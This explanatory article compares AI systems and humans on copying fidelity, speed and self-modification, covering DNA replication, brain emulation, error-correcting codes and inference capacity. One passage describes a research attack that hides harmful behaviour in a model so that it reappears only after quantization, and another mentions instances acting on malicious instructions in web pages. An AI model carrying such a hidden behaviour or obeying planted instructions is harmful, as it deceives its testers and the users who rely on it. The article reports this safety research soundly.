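# Digital and biological substrates compared: copying, speed of change and self-modification in AI systems and humans

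## What is being compared when we compare digital and biological substrates?

The substrate of a mind or organism is the physical material that stores and processes its information. In humans this is DNA and neural tissue, and in artificial intelligence (AI) systems it is computer chips and files. Comparisons of the two usually focus on practical properties, such as how exactly and easily the information can be copied, how fast the material works, and how far a system made of it can alter itself.

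These properties matter to AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, because they affect what a digital system could do against the wishes of the people who run it. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), an early survey of the subject, places the main risk in digital minds that have very different goals from humanity's and, as a group, more power to achieve them. Digital systems also have disadvantages. For instance, they need far more energy than brains, and their operators can pause and resume them, which nobody can do with a person.

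### The parts on each side

A human carries information in the genome, the DNA sequence that nearly every cell holds and that directs the growth of the body. An individual's inherited genetic information is called its genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from it are called its phenotype. The brain is part of the phenotype. It stores what a person learns mainly in the strengths of the connections between nerve cells, and a child inherits none of that learning through the genome. Children instead acquire their parents' knowledge through culture, by example, language, schooling and books.

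Current AI systems, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, divide differently, into hardware, code and weights. The hardware is usually specialised chips in a data centre. The code defines an artificial neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units, and how signals pass through it. The weights are numbers that set the strength of each connection, and together with the code they determine how the model behaves. They come from training rather than being written by hand. A program repeatedly feeds examples to the network, measures the error in its output and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. The standard way to calculate these adjustments is backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network to find how much each connection contributed to it.

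Inference is the use of the finished model to turn an input into an output while the weights stay fixed. Each running copy is an instance, with a working memory that holds its own conversation or task. Users can easily mistake this memory for learning, although the weights do not change. An opinion piece in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, *인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), explains that a chatbot seems to learn during a conversation because the system attaches the earlier remarks to the next input.

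| Role | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Physical machinery | Body and neural tissue | Chips and storage |
| Inherited plan | Genome | Code, and in part the weights |
| Lasting knowledge | Connections in the brain | Weights |
| Task at hand | Working memory | Working memory of the instance |
| Knowledge outside the individual | Culture | Training data, stored notes, human culture |

Parts of digital and biological systems correspond only roughly, and a model's weights are the hardest to match. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) liken source code to DNA and a program's memory state to lifetime experience. That comparison has no separate place for weights. Weights come from training on data, much as a person's knowledge comes from experience. But they also behave like a genome in that every instance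 of a model starts with the full set and leaves it unchanged in ordinary use. Developers also create new models by training an existing model's weights further, a process called fine-tuning, which is another way weights resemble a genome.

When applied to an AI system, the word genotype can mean the code alone or the code and weights together. Under the first definition, a fine-tuned model has the same genotype as its parent and has only learned something. Under the second, it has a new genotype, and it has inherited what its parent learned in training. Neither usage is wrong, but the meaning of a claim about AI "evolution" can depend on which one is used.

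There are other mismatches. A genome directs the building of the body that carries it, but a weights file does not build the chip it runs on. A person is one body with one brain, while "the AI" may mean a set of weights or any of the thousands of instances run from it. Human newborns have yet to learn any culture, whereas a language model contains it from the start because its training data consist largely of what people have written.

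### Software that can leave its hardware

Digital models are easy to copy because engineers deliberately separated software from hardware. Chirimuuta (2026) explains in *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* that a digital circuit treats any voltage within one range as 0 and any voltage within another as 1, and that designers make sure movement or a change of temperature will not normally push a voltage out of its range. No two chips are physically identical, but these ranges keep small differences from affecting the computation. The instruction set architecture sits above the circuits and is the fixed list of basic operations that a family of processors carries out. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) identifies this list as the boundary between software and hardware. Manufacturers may build the processors in different ways, and the same program will run on all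 of them.

Brains have no such boundary. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped introduce backpropagation, explained why in a 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm he backs. What a connection strength means in a brain depends on which neurons it joins, how each of them responds, the delays between them, and even the chemicals in the local blood supply, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. Hinton also called it nonsense to hope for immortality by uploading oneself to a computer, because one would have to carry over all those other properties as well as the connection strengths.

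Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal computation. The blog New Savanna (2022), quoting a press report of his conference keynote that year, gives his definition: "the knowledge that the system has learned and the hardware, are inseparable." When the hardware fails, the knowledge is lost. A digital model is immortal in this sense, because its weights will work on any machine that behaves the same way. According to the abstract of his 2025 *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, a model can survive the destruction of all its computers as long as its connection strengths are stored somewhere.

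The terms "mortal" and "immortal" computation need some care. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* found no positive definition of mortal computation, so it defined it as any computation that is not immortal. Immortality is a property of the stored weights, and a running instance is lost when its process stops unless someone has saved its working memory. Hinton also often says that digital copies do exactly the same thing. OhmyNews objects that this is true of the stored file but often not of the running program, because parallel arithmetic on different hardware can give slightly different results. The objection is fair, but these rounding differences are far smaller than the differences between two brains.

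In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton writes that digital computing requires high energy and precise fabrication but lets the same model run on physically different pieces of hardware. His alternative is analog hardware, which computes directly with physical quantities. For example, if a component's conductance G represents a weight and the voltage V across it represents an input, the current through it is G × V. Where several such currents meet in one wire, they add up to a weighted sum, the basic operation of a neural network, without using logic gates.

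Chirimuuta uses the example of signalling with a human arm to illustrate how an analog code can carry more information than a digital one. A digital code allows the arm two positions, so it conveys one bit. An analog code uses the whole range of angles, so an observer who can distinguish eight of them gets three bits from the same arm. The drawback is that noise makes neighbouring angles easy to confuse.

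Analog networks are mortal because manufacturing leaves every analog chip slightly different. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a learning algorithm can work around the irregularities of its own chip, but the resulting network suits only that chip. Backpropagation is a poor method here because it needs a perfect model of how every unit responded. Hinton proposed a substitute called Forward-Forward, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. It runs the network once on real data and once on artificial "negative" data, then combines the two results to adjust the weights. He imagined a toaster with the power of the language model GPT-3 that would cost a few dollars and run on a few watts. It would know very little when bought and would have to learn about bread from experience, and every other toaster would have to be trained separately.

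A younger machine can still acquire a mortal machine's knowledge by learning to mimic its outputs, a process Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful. The word "mortal" may slightly overstate the barrier, because engineers who measured every component of two analog chips could perhaps work out settings that make the second behave like the first. But that would be laborious for each pair of chips, while copying a digital file takes one command.

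Hinton soon judged that the trade-off favoured digital computation. In 2022 he had presented mortal computation as perhaps the only way to run a very large network on a few watts. The abstract of his May 2023 Cambridge lecture, published in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's notice *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), uses the same contrast to conclude that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge. His reasons were that identical copies can pool what they learn and that backpropagation scales much better than any method yet found for analog hardware.

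### Lists of digital advantages

Hinton's contrast concerns one property from which others follow. Writers on advanced AI had been compiling broader lists of differences for a decade before. Sotala considered both artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability, and uploads, hypothetical human minds transferred to computers. He sorted their possible advantages into four groups. The first was hardware, with greater speed, parallel capacity and memory. The second was self-improvement, including better algorithms, new mental modules for particular kinds of problem, and the ability to edit motivation to remove boredom or fatigue. The third was co-operation, including copying, the transfer of skills, clearer communication, and the absence of conflict between copies that share a goal. The fourth was freedom from human handicaps, such as biased reasoning and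 a habit of modelling every other mind as if it were human.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) lists ten advantages of digital agents over biological ones, and AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list. Five concern hardware: the speed of the computing elements, the speed of communication between them, their number, storage capacity, and an item that includes reliability, lifespan and sensors. The other five concern software: ease of editing, ease of duplication, co-ordination of goals among copies, shared memory, and new modules and algorithms. Bostrom granted that the brain's computing power still compared well with that of digital computers at the time. He also noted that minds can swap memories directly only if they store them in a common format, which the first emulated brains would lack.

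The table in Genewein and colleagues lists six advantages of digital systems: input and output speed, internal processing speed, working memory and memorisation, substrate independence, lossless replication, and high-bandwidth sharing of experience. It includes only advantages that grow with more computing power. It leaves out self-modification because the report treats recursive improvement separately, as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Human biases and the unity of purpose among copies no longer appear on the list either. The report also names disadvantages. Analog computation could use less energy, and a digital system has to convert signals whenever it deals with the physical world. The report also cites Neil Lawrence's argument that the low bandwidth of human communication is partly a benefit, because it forces people to form deep models and abstractions that a high-bandwidth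 machine may never need.

Speed, memory, copying and the transfer of learned material appear in all three inventories. Much of this overlap comes from the separation of software from hardware. A program that does not depend on a particular machine can move to a faster or larger one and can run on many at once.

All three mainly list what digital systems permit. Sotala said it was an open question how far anyone could realise the advantages. He noted that copying helps only where there is hardware to run the copies, and that most of the non-hardware advantages require minds that are easy to modify. A system with access to its own code must also understand its architecture well enough to know which changes are sensible, and being digital does not provide that understanding. Genewein and colleagues likewise attach "in principle" to many of their claims, although some entries already describe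 working systems. For example, language models take in several books within seconds and have memorised large parts of the internet. But the report says only that a running system could migrate between computers mid-task. If OhmyNews is right that training happens mostly in concentrated bouts before a new version comes out, continuous learning across deployed copies is further off than Hinton's phrasing suggests.

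### Could a brain's abilities run on a chip?

Philosophers call a system medium-independent if what it does does not depend on what it is made of. In Morse code, for example, only the difference between short and long signals matters, so flashes, sounds and pencil marks work equally well. The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini argues that cognition is computation and therefore also medium-independent, which would mean that silicon could in principle do what neurons do.

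Chirimuuta thinks medium independence should be judged by what is feasible in practice, not in principle. She calls a system practically medium-independent if humans could realistically implement some formal description of it in a fundamentally different material. That description must also be rich enough to account for everything the system is known to do. Digital computers meet this standard, but she argues that brains almost certainly don't. Nerve cells take a lot of resources to build and maintain, so natural selection favoured brains that signal efficiently. The most efficient way to signal is to use what the material already does. The brain therefore does most of its signalling through local chemical reactions, which use little energy, and uses more demanding electrical spikes for fast, long-range messages. A medium-independent system instead leaves most properties of its material unused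 and has to stop them from interfering, with fans and other measures that take energy which, on her account, evolving brains could not spare.

Chirimuuta concludes from this that human-like AGI on digital hardware is not feasible. *Mortal Computation* (2023) makes the milder claim that AGI may require researchers to consider mortal computation, even if they need not abandon immortal computation entirely. Zoe Drayson has defended medium independence against such arguments. She accepts that the physics of neurons affects how they compute, but argues that to compute is to implement a formal system, and a formal system is not tied to any material. Chirimuuta answers that this makes no practical difference if the alternative implementation would need a data centre the size of Asia.

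Chirimuuta's evolutionary argument makes it plausible that brains use their chemistry for thinking, but it is less convincing as proof that nothing simpler could produce the same abilities. She acknowledges that neuroscientists still disagree about how much detail a model can omit, and she cites a highly simplified model of the cortex that performed surprisingly well. She also leaves to later work estimating how much computing power a simulation that includes the chemistry would need, so "not feasible" is only a reasonable bet.

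Her claim is also limited to human-like AGI, by which she means a system that has the full set of human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, and achieves them by approximating the brain's own algorithms. She expressly allows that artificial networks may have an alien form of intelligence, now or later. If she is right, uploads are out of reach, and the parts of Sotala's and Bostrom's lists that concern digitised humans would not apply. People could not gain the advantages of copying by moving to silicon, and biology would remain more energy-efficient.

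Existing AI models would remain as copyable as they are today, because their weights have always been digital and never had to be extracted from living tissue. Genewein and colleagues write that the same AI can run on any sufficiently powerful digital computer, but Chirimuuta observes that today's deep-learning models arguably depend on their medium in practice, since only specialised hardware can run them at a feasible cost. A copied weights file is complete wherever it is stored, but it does nothing until a person or a program runs it on suitable hardware.

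## How exactly can DNA, brains and digital files be copied?

Copying fidelity means how closely a copy matches its original. Biologists and engineers both measure it in errors per unit of information copied. This works for DNA and computer files because both are digital. DNA is written in four chemical letters and a file in two, so each letter in a copy is either right or wrong. Nobody has yet copied a brain, which stores learning in physical quantities that vary continuously.

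### How cells copy DNA

DNA consists of two strands wound around each other, each a chain of units called nucleotides. Every nucleotide carries one of four bases: adenine (A), thymine (T), guanine (G) or cytosine (C). Between the strands, A pairs with T and G with C, so the sequence of either strand determines the other. To copy the molecule, a cell separates the strands, and an enzyme called DNA polymerase builds a new matching strand along each one.

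Base pairing alone is not very reliable. In *Molecular Biology of the Cell*, Alberts, Johnson and Lewis (2002) point out that G can pair with T if the shape of the helix changes slightly, and that each base occasionally takes a rare form that pairs with the wrong partner. The polymerase screens out many of these errors. It changes shape before it attaches a nucleotide, and a wrong nucleotide is more likely than a correct one to fall away during the change. In *Fidelity of DNA replication*, Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk (2018) estimate that polymerases still insert about one wrong nucleotide in every 10,000 to 100,000.

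The next safeguard is proofreading. A polymerase has difficulty extending a strand whose last nucleotide does not match its partner. The end of the strand moves to a second active site, usually on the same enzyme, which cuts off the wrong nucleotide so that copying can resume. Bębenek and Ziuzia-Graczyk estimate that proofreading improves accuracy 100-fold to 1,000-fold.

Mismatch repair corrects errors that the polymerase leaves behind. Repair proteins detect the distortion that a mismatched pair causes in the helix, cut out a stretch of the new strand and rebuild it from the old one. They have to tell the strands apart, because if they chose one at random, they would copy the error into the old strand half the time. The bacterium *E. coli* marks its old strands with small chemical tags that new strands lack at first, while human cells recognize the new strand by breaks in it. *Mutator Suppression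 and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* reports that deleting a repair gene raised the mutation rate 157-fold in yeast whose polymerase could not proofread, which means that repair had been removing more than 99% of the errors.

*Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* works through the three steps for one division of a human cell, which has to copy 6.4 billion base pairs, or 12.8 billion nucleotides.

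| Stage | Errors per nucleotide | Errors per cell division |
|---|---|---|
| After selection by the polymerase | 1 in 100,000 | About 128,000 |
| After proofreading | 1 in 10 million | About 1,280 |
| After mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 |

These are round numbers, and estimates of the last step vary. Alberts and colleagues estimate that mismatch repair reduces errors by a factor of 100 rather than 1,000, and they give an overall rate of about one mistake in a billion nucleotides. *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* gives a lower rate for humans of one in 10 billion.

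According to *Fidelity in Archaeal Information Processing*, microorganisms as different as bacteria and fungi make a similar number of mutations each time they copy their genome, roughly 0.003 to 0.004. Two heat-loving species have error rates five times lower, which suggests that other cells could copy more accurately if selection favoured using the extra resources this takes. Cells also put fewer resources into accuracy where errors matter less. They make about one mistake in 10,000 when they copy DNA into RNA, a working copy that they do not pass on to the next generation.

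### New mutations in each child

The mutation rate per human generation is much higher than the rate per cell division. Many divisions separate a fertilised egg from the eggs or sperm that the resulting adult produces, and DNA also suffers damage between divisions. A common estimate is 1.2 new single-letter changes per 100 million bases per generation. A child inherits about 6 billion bases, 3 billion from each parent, so the expected number of new changes is:

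6,000,000,000 × 0.000000012 = 72

Family studies support a figure of this size. *Large, three-generation human families reveal post-zygotic mosaicism and variability in germline mutation* examined 33 families and found a median rate of 1.10 single-letter changes per 100 million bases. Over 6.4 billion bases, this came to 70.1 changes per child. Each child also had an average of 5.9 small insertions or deletions.

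Newer sequencing methods find more new mutations. Most earlier studies read DNA in pieces of 150 to 200 letters, which are hard to place in repetitive parts of the genome. *Long-read sequencing of families reveals increased germline and postzygotic mutation rates* (Noyes, Sui and colleagues, 2026) used much longer pieces to study 73 children from 42 families, and found an average of 95 new mutations per child, of which 87.5 were single-letter changes. The rate was 1.30 per 100 million letters for changes arising in the parents' eggs and sperm or the cells that produce them, and a further 0.23 for changes in the first cell divisions after fertilisation. The study recruited families affected by autism, but affected children did not differ significantly from their unaffected siblings in the number of new mutations.

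In *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025) combined five sequencing methods in one family of 28 people and estimated 98 to 206 new mutations per generation. Only 74.5 of these were single-letter changes. Much of the rest came from stretches where a short sequence repeats many times in a row and the number of repeats easily changes. "About 70" is therefore still a reasonable estimate for single-letter changes, though perhaps a little low, while the total for all kinds of mutation is probably 100 or more.

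The mutation rate also depends on the parents' ages. Noyes and colleagues found about 1.3 additional mutations for each year of the father's age and about 0.5 for each year of the mother's, so a 40-year-old father passes on about 26 more new mutations than a 20-year-old.

Even without mutations, a child would not be a copy of either parent. People have two versions of each of 23 chromosomes and pass on one from each pair. That alone gives 2²³, or about 8.4 million, possible combinations from each parent. The paired chromosomes also usually exchange segments before a parent passes one on. Porubsky and colleagues located 1,503 exchange points in 22 children, about 68 per child. Sexual reproduction copies stretches of DNA accurately but breaks up the combination that made the parent genetically unique. Identical twins share a genome, but only because one embryo split in two.

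### Eigen's error threshold

Copying errors limit how much information natural selection can preserve. The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. A longer genome picks up more errors each time it is copied, and beyond a certain length, faulty versions appear faster than selection can remove them.

Takeuchi, Poorthuis and Hogeweg (2005), in *Phenotypic error threshold; additivity and epistasis in RNA evolution*, derive the limit from a simple competition. Suppose the fittest type of molecule makes σ copies in the time that any other type makes one, and that it copies each base correctly with probability q. A molecule of N bases then produces a perfect copy with probability qᴺ. If every error destroys its advantage, the fittest type survives only if σ × qᴺ is greater than 1. When errors are rare, this gives a maximum length of approximately:

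N = ln σ / (1 − q)

With a tenfold advantage and a 5% error rate, which Takeuchi and colleagues consider plausible for RNA molecules that copy RNA, the limit on genome length is about 46 bases. This creates a paradox for the origin of life, because a genome can't grow long without accurate copying, but it must already be long to encode the machinery that makes copying accurate.

Harmless mutations raise the maximum length somewhat. If a fraction λ of single changes has no effect on the molecule's function, the limit becomes N = ln(1/σ) / ln(q + (1 − q)λ). Setting λ to 0.4 raises the maximum from about 46 bases to about 76. Takeuchi and colleagues tested the formula by simulating the evolution of an RNA molecule of 76 bases. The formula predicted that the best form would disappear at an error rate of 5%, and in the simulation it disappeared between 4.5% and 4.8%.

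The threshold is less general than the formula suggests. *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics* notes that its position, and even its existence, depends on how mutations affect reproduction. Most calculations assume one best sequence and no lethal mutations, which is unrealistic. A population that crosses the threshold loses its favoured genotype but does not necessarily go extinct, a distinction made in *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005). The concept has been most useful for viruses, which copy themselves inaccurately. In the simulations in *Stochastic Simulations Suggest that HIV-1 Survives Close to Its Error Threshold*, the tolerable error rate was roughly inversely proportional to genome length, as Eigen's theory predicts.

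The simple formula fails for humans. With 1.3 errors per 100 million bases and a tenfold advantage, it gives a maximum genome length of about 177 million bases, but an egg or sperm carries about 3 billion. Human genomes can exceed the limit partly because most changes to human DNA have little or no effect. The formula also describes asexual copying, so it fits early life and viruses better than humans.

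### What copying a brain would require

Identical twins start with the same genome, yet neither has the other's memories. Eggs and sperm carry DNA, but biologists know of no mechanism that writes the brain's learned connections into it.

Lack of space in the genome may not be the main obstacle. The genome's three billion bases can hold about 6 billion bits, at two bits each, and Bostrom, in a passage reprinted by AI Impacts, cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about one billion bits. But a full description of the brain's wiring would not fit in the genome. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, and even one bit for each would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity.

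The proposed method for copying a brain is whole brain emulation, in which researchers would scan a brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. For today's most detailed scans, researchers chemically preserve brain tissue, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve cell from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which cells connect to which.

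The fruit fly is the most complex animal for which scientists have a complete adult brain map. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a working simulation built from a version of the map. When the researchers stimulated its taste neurons, the simulation correctly predicted which other neurons help the fly to feed. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems presented a virtual fly body controlled by a brain model of this kind.

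These simulations do not copy an individual fly's mind. Shiu's model treats all neurons as the same simple electrical unit and leaves out most of the chemical signalling between them. It shows that wiring alone can explain some behaviour, but gives no reason to think that the fly's memories were copied. The roundworm *C. elegans* is another reason for caution. Biologists published a map of its 302 neurons in 1986, but no simulation yet reproduces everything the worm does.

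For mammals, researchers have mapped only pieces of the brain. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (MICrONS Consortium, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse brain with over 200,000 cells and about 500 million connections. Before preserving the tissue, the team recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. Such recordings let researchers compare a simulation with what the living tissue did. Later in 2025, the Allen Institute and Japanese partners simulated a mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. They built it from data on many animals, so it was a model of mouse cortex in general and not a copy of one mouse's.

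A human brain is more than a million times the size of the MICrONS sample. A separate project that imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same resolution, a brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would produce about 1.7 million petabytes. The images would show the size of each connection, which gives some indication of its strength, but they would not directly show how each cell responds to signals or how its connections change with learning. Hinton said an upload would need to carry over these properties, among others.

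There is also no obvious way to check the copy. Slicing the brain destroys it, so nobody could compare the copy with the original, and recordings made beforehand would cover only a small part of what the brain could do.

### How computers detect and correct errors

Checking a file is much easier. Computers add extra bits that depend on the data and use them to find errors. The Hamming code, for example, adds three check bits to four bits of data. Each check bit makes the number of 1s in one group of bits even. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd in every group that contains it. Each bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the computer can tell from the odd groups which bit is wrong and flip it back.

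Memory in servers commonly uses a larger code, with eight check bits for every 64 bits of data. It corrects any single-bit error in a group and detects any two. If each bit has a one-in-a-billion chance of flipping between checks, about 6 in every 100 million unprotected groups would contain an error. With the code, correction fails only if at least two bits in a group flip, which has a chance of about 3 in a million billion. This calculation assumes independent errors, but real faults often affect neighbouring bits together, so engineers use stronger codes where the risk is higher.

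A checksum is a short number calculated from an entire file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit checksum, and changing any bit of the file gives a completely different result. A computer that receives a copy calculates the checksum again and compares it with the original's. The chance that a randomly damaged file would pass is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. A failed check does not show where the damage is, but the computer can fetch the file again.

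Cells have no equivalent of a file's checksum. Mismatch repair works only while the old strand still holds the correct base. If the cell copies its DNA again before repairing a mismatch, one of the new molecules will have the wrong base with a matching partner, and the repair proteins can no longer detect the error. Each generation passes on earlier mutations along with new ones. The thousandth copy of a file can be as accurate as the first because each can be checked against the same checksum. AI systems can still evolve if people change them deliberately.

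### A model with a trillion weights

Consider a model with one trillion weights, each stored as a 16-bit number. Its file contains 16 trillion bits, or two terabytes. Makers of data-centre hard drives commonly specify no more than one unrecoverable error for every 10¹⁵ bits read. If each such error meant one wrong bit, the expected number in a copy would be:

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000,000,000 = 0.016

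That is about one wrong bit in every 60 copies. In practice, an unrecoverable error usually makes a whole block of data unreadable. The drive reports the error, so the system can read the block from another copy.

At the human mutation rate of 1.2 per 100 million, the same file would contain about 192,000 wrong bits. This comparison is somewhat unfair because the mutation rate covers a whole human generation, not one act of copying. The error rate for a single cell division, one in 10 billion, would give about 1,600 wrong bits. Each DNA base also holds two bits, so the file would need only 8 trillion bases and would have half as many errors. Even then, the digital copy would be tens of thousands of times more accurate, before any checksum is used.

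The model would stop working if it were copied with errors at the human rate. In a common 16-bit format, flipping one particular bit of a typical weight multiplies the weight by about 3 × 10³⁸. Of 192,000 random errors, about 12,000 would hit that bit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found that removing just one particular weight could destroy a model's ability to write coherent text. Human genomes tolerate random changes better, which is one reason people can live with dozens of new mutations. Digital systems need their high copying accuracy partly because they lack this tolerance.

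### Faults in real hardware

Computer hardware makes errors. Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber (2009), in *DRAM Errors in the Wild*, studied memory in Google's servers over two and a half years. Each year, about a third of the machines and more than 8% of the memory modules had at least one correctable error. About 1.3% of machines a year had an error that the system could detect but not correct. The hardware is now old, but the study showed that memory errors were far more common than laboratory tests had suggested.

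Silent data corruption is harder to deal with, because a processor gives a wrong answer without reporting a fault. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit and colleagues at Facebook, 2021) describes a processor that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. The error made software treat some files as empty, and data went missing. *Cores That Don't Count* (Google engineers, 2021) reports a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines.

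Such faults also occur when companies train AI models. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 chips. Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any cases it didn't notice.

A checksum can show whether a file has changed since the checksum was calculated, but not whether the contents were right to begin with. If a faulty chip alters a weight during training and nobody notices, the error becomes part of the finished model. Every exact copy will contain the error and still match the checksum.

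### When copies behave differently

Developers often change a model deliberately when they copy it. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory and usually costs less to run. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, but a 4-bit number only 16. The software typically divides the weights into small groups, chooses a scale for each group and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. At 4 bits per weight, the two-terabyte model shrinks to a little over half a terabyte, and nobody can recover the exact original weights from the smaller file.

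A compressed model may score almost the same on tests as the original while giving different answers. Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that compression made some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct. These changes largely cancelled out, so the overall score hid how much the model's behaviour had changed.

An attacker could also exploit the difference between a model and its quantized copy. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) trained a model to behave harmfully, then trained the behaviour out of the full-precision version while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value as before. The model appeared safe in tests at full precision, but the harmful behaviour returned after quantization. Ordinary quantization need not make a model dangerous, but because this attack is possible,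 a safety test on the original file is not enough for a compressed version.

Two instances running from the same file can also give different answers, most often because the program is designed to choose its output partly at random. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word, and the program usually picks one at random in proportion to them. Operators can make the program always take the most probable token instead, but small differences in arithmetic may remain, because computers round numbers and the order of a calculation can therefore affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, while subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 1 gives 1.

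Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, examined this effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They gave a model the same question 1,000 times with random choice turned off and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which tiny differences in the arithmetic began to change which token the model ranked highest. The main cause was that servers process requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order of the calculations. When the researchers rewrote the calculations to avoid this, all 1,000 answers were the same, although the model ran more slowly. Operators who accept the slower speed can therefore remove much of this variation.

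Copies can also become different after they are made. Fine-tuning a copy produces a new file whose checksum no longer matches the original's. Even instances with identical weights can behave differently because they receive different inputs. One instance might read a web page containing false information or a malicious instruction and act on it, while another never reads the page.

The "lossless replication" that Genewein and colleagues list as a digital advantage covers a system's memory state as well as its code. An operator can therefore save an instance partway through a task and start several copies from that point, each with the same weights and working memory. "Lossless" refers only to this stored information, and the copies may still behave differently, even with identical inputs, unless the operator also controls the random choices and the order of the arithmetic.

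## How many copies can be made and run, and at what cost?

Copying an AI model takes minutes and costs almost nothing, but every running instance needs a share of chips, memory and electricity, and the hardware accounts for most of the cost. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call fast and exact reproduction one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available".

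### Copying a model and raising a person

The trillion-weight model from the previous section fills two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Data centres commonly use network links that carry 100 gigabits per second, so sending the file over one of them takes:

16,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 160 seconds

This assumes that the link runs at full speed and the storage at both ends keeps up. Over a fast home connection of 1 gigabit per second, the same transfer takes about four and a half hours. If every machine that has the file sends it to one more machine, the number of copies doubles each round, and ten rounds over the faster link supply more than 1,000 machines in about 27 minutes.

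Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, roughly four million times as long as the 160-second transfer. The US Department of Agriculture estimated in 2017 that middle-income parents would spend about $234,000 on a child born in 2015 by the age of 17, excluding university fees. Shulman and Bostrom write that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully developed copy of the newest version, while people need nine months to produce a baby.

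The first copy of a model is expensive, however. Training takes months and can cost more than $100 million. Developers only have to do this once, because every later copy contains what the model learned. Medical schools, by contrast, take as long to train the thousandth doctor as the first.

A group of chips loads a model's weights once and uses them to serve dozens of instances, each with its own working memory. If the weights are already loaded and the chips have spare capacity, starting another instance takes about as long as sending it a message. The number of instances that can run therefore depends mainly on the hardware.

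### From a training budget to running instances

One way to estimate how many instances of a model a developer could run is to calculate how many the machines that trained it could run once training ends. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives a rule of thumb for the computation involved. To process one token, a network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, so inference takes about two operations per weight. Training also needs backpropagation, which adds about four more, for a total of about six. The computation used to train a model could therefore run inference on about three times as many tokens as the model trained on.

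Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta reported for Llama 3, and the training takes 100 days. In another 100 days, the same machines could process 45 trillion tokens. An instance that produces 50 tokens per second would in that time produce:

50 × 86,400 × 100 = 432,000,000 tokens

Dividing 45 trillion by 432 million gives about 104,000 instances. More generally, if D is the number of training tokens, s the speed of each instance in tokens per second and T the length of the training run in seconds, the number of instances is 3D / (s × T). The number of weights cancels out because a larger model needs proportionally more computation both to train and to run. The machines could run more instances if each ran more slowly, with about 520,000 at 10 tokens per second.

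The calculation assumes that chips work as efficiently in inference as in training, but they usually don't. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can process thousands of tokens at once. An instance writing an answer must finish each token before it starts the next, and the chips must fetch the weights from memory each time. Instances served together can share each fetch, but the arithmetic units are still idle much of the time because data arrives too slowly. At a quarter of the training efficiency, the same machines would run about 26,000 instances.

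Memory can impose a similar limit. An instance's working memory grows with the length of its task, by about half a megabyte per token for the largest Llama 3 model, judging from its design. A task of 100,000 tokens would therefore need about 50 gigabytes. The training run in the example would need about 26,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, if they reached 40% of their maximum speed. A group of 64 such chips has about 5.1 terabytes. The model's weights take up 2 terabytes, which leaves room for 62 instances, so all the chips together could hold about 25,000. Newer chips have more memory and newer models need less of it per token, so the limit is probably looser today.

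Reinforcement learning raises the estimate. In this stage of training, the model attempts many tasks, and the training program strengthens the behaviour that scored well. Generating the attempts takes a lot of computing, which the figure of 15 trillion tokens doesn't include. If reinforcement learning used as much computing as the rest of training, within the same 100 days, the developer would have needed twice as many machines, which could run about 208,000 instances.

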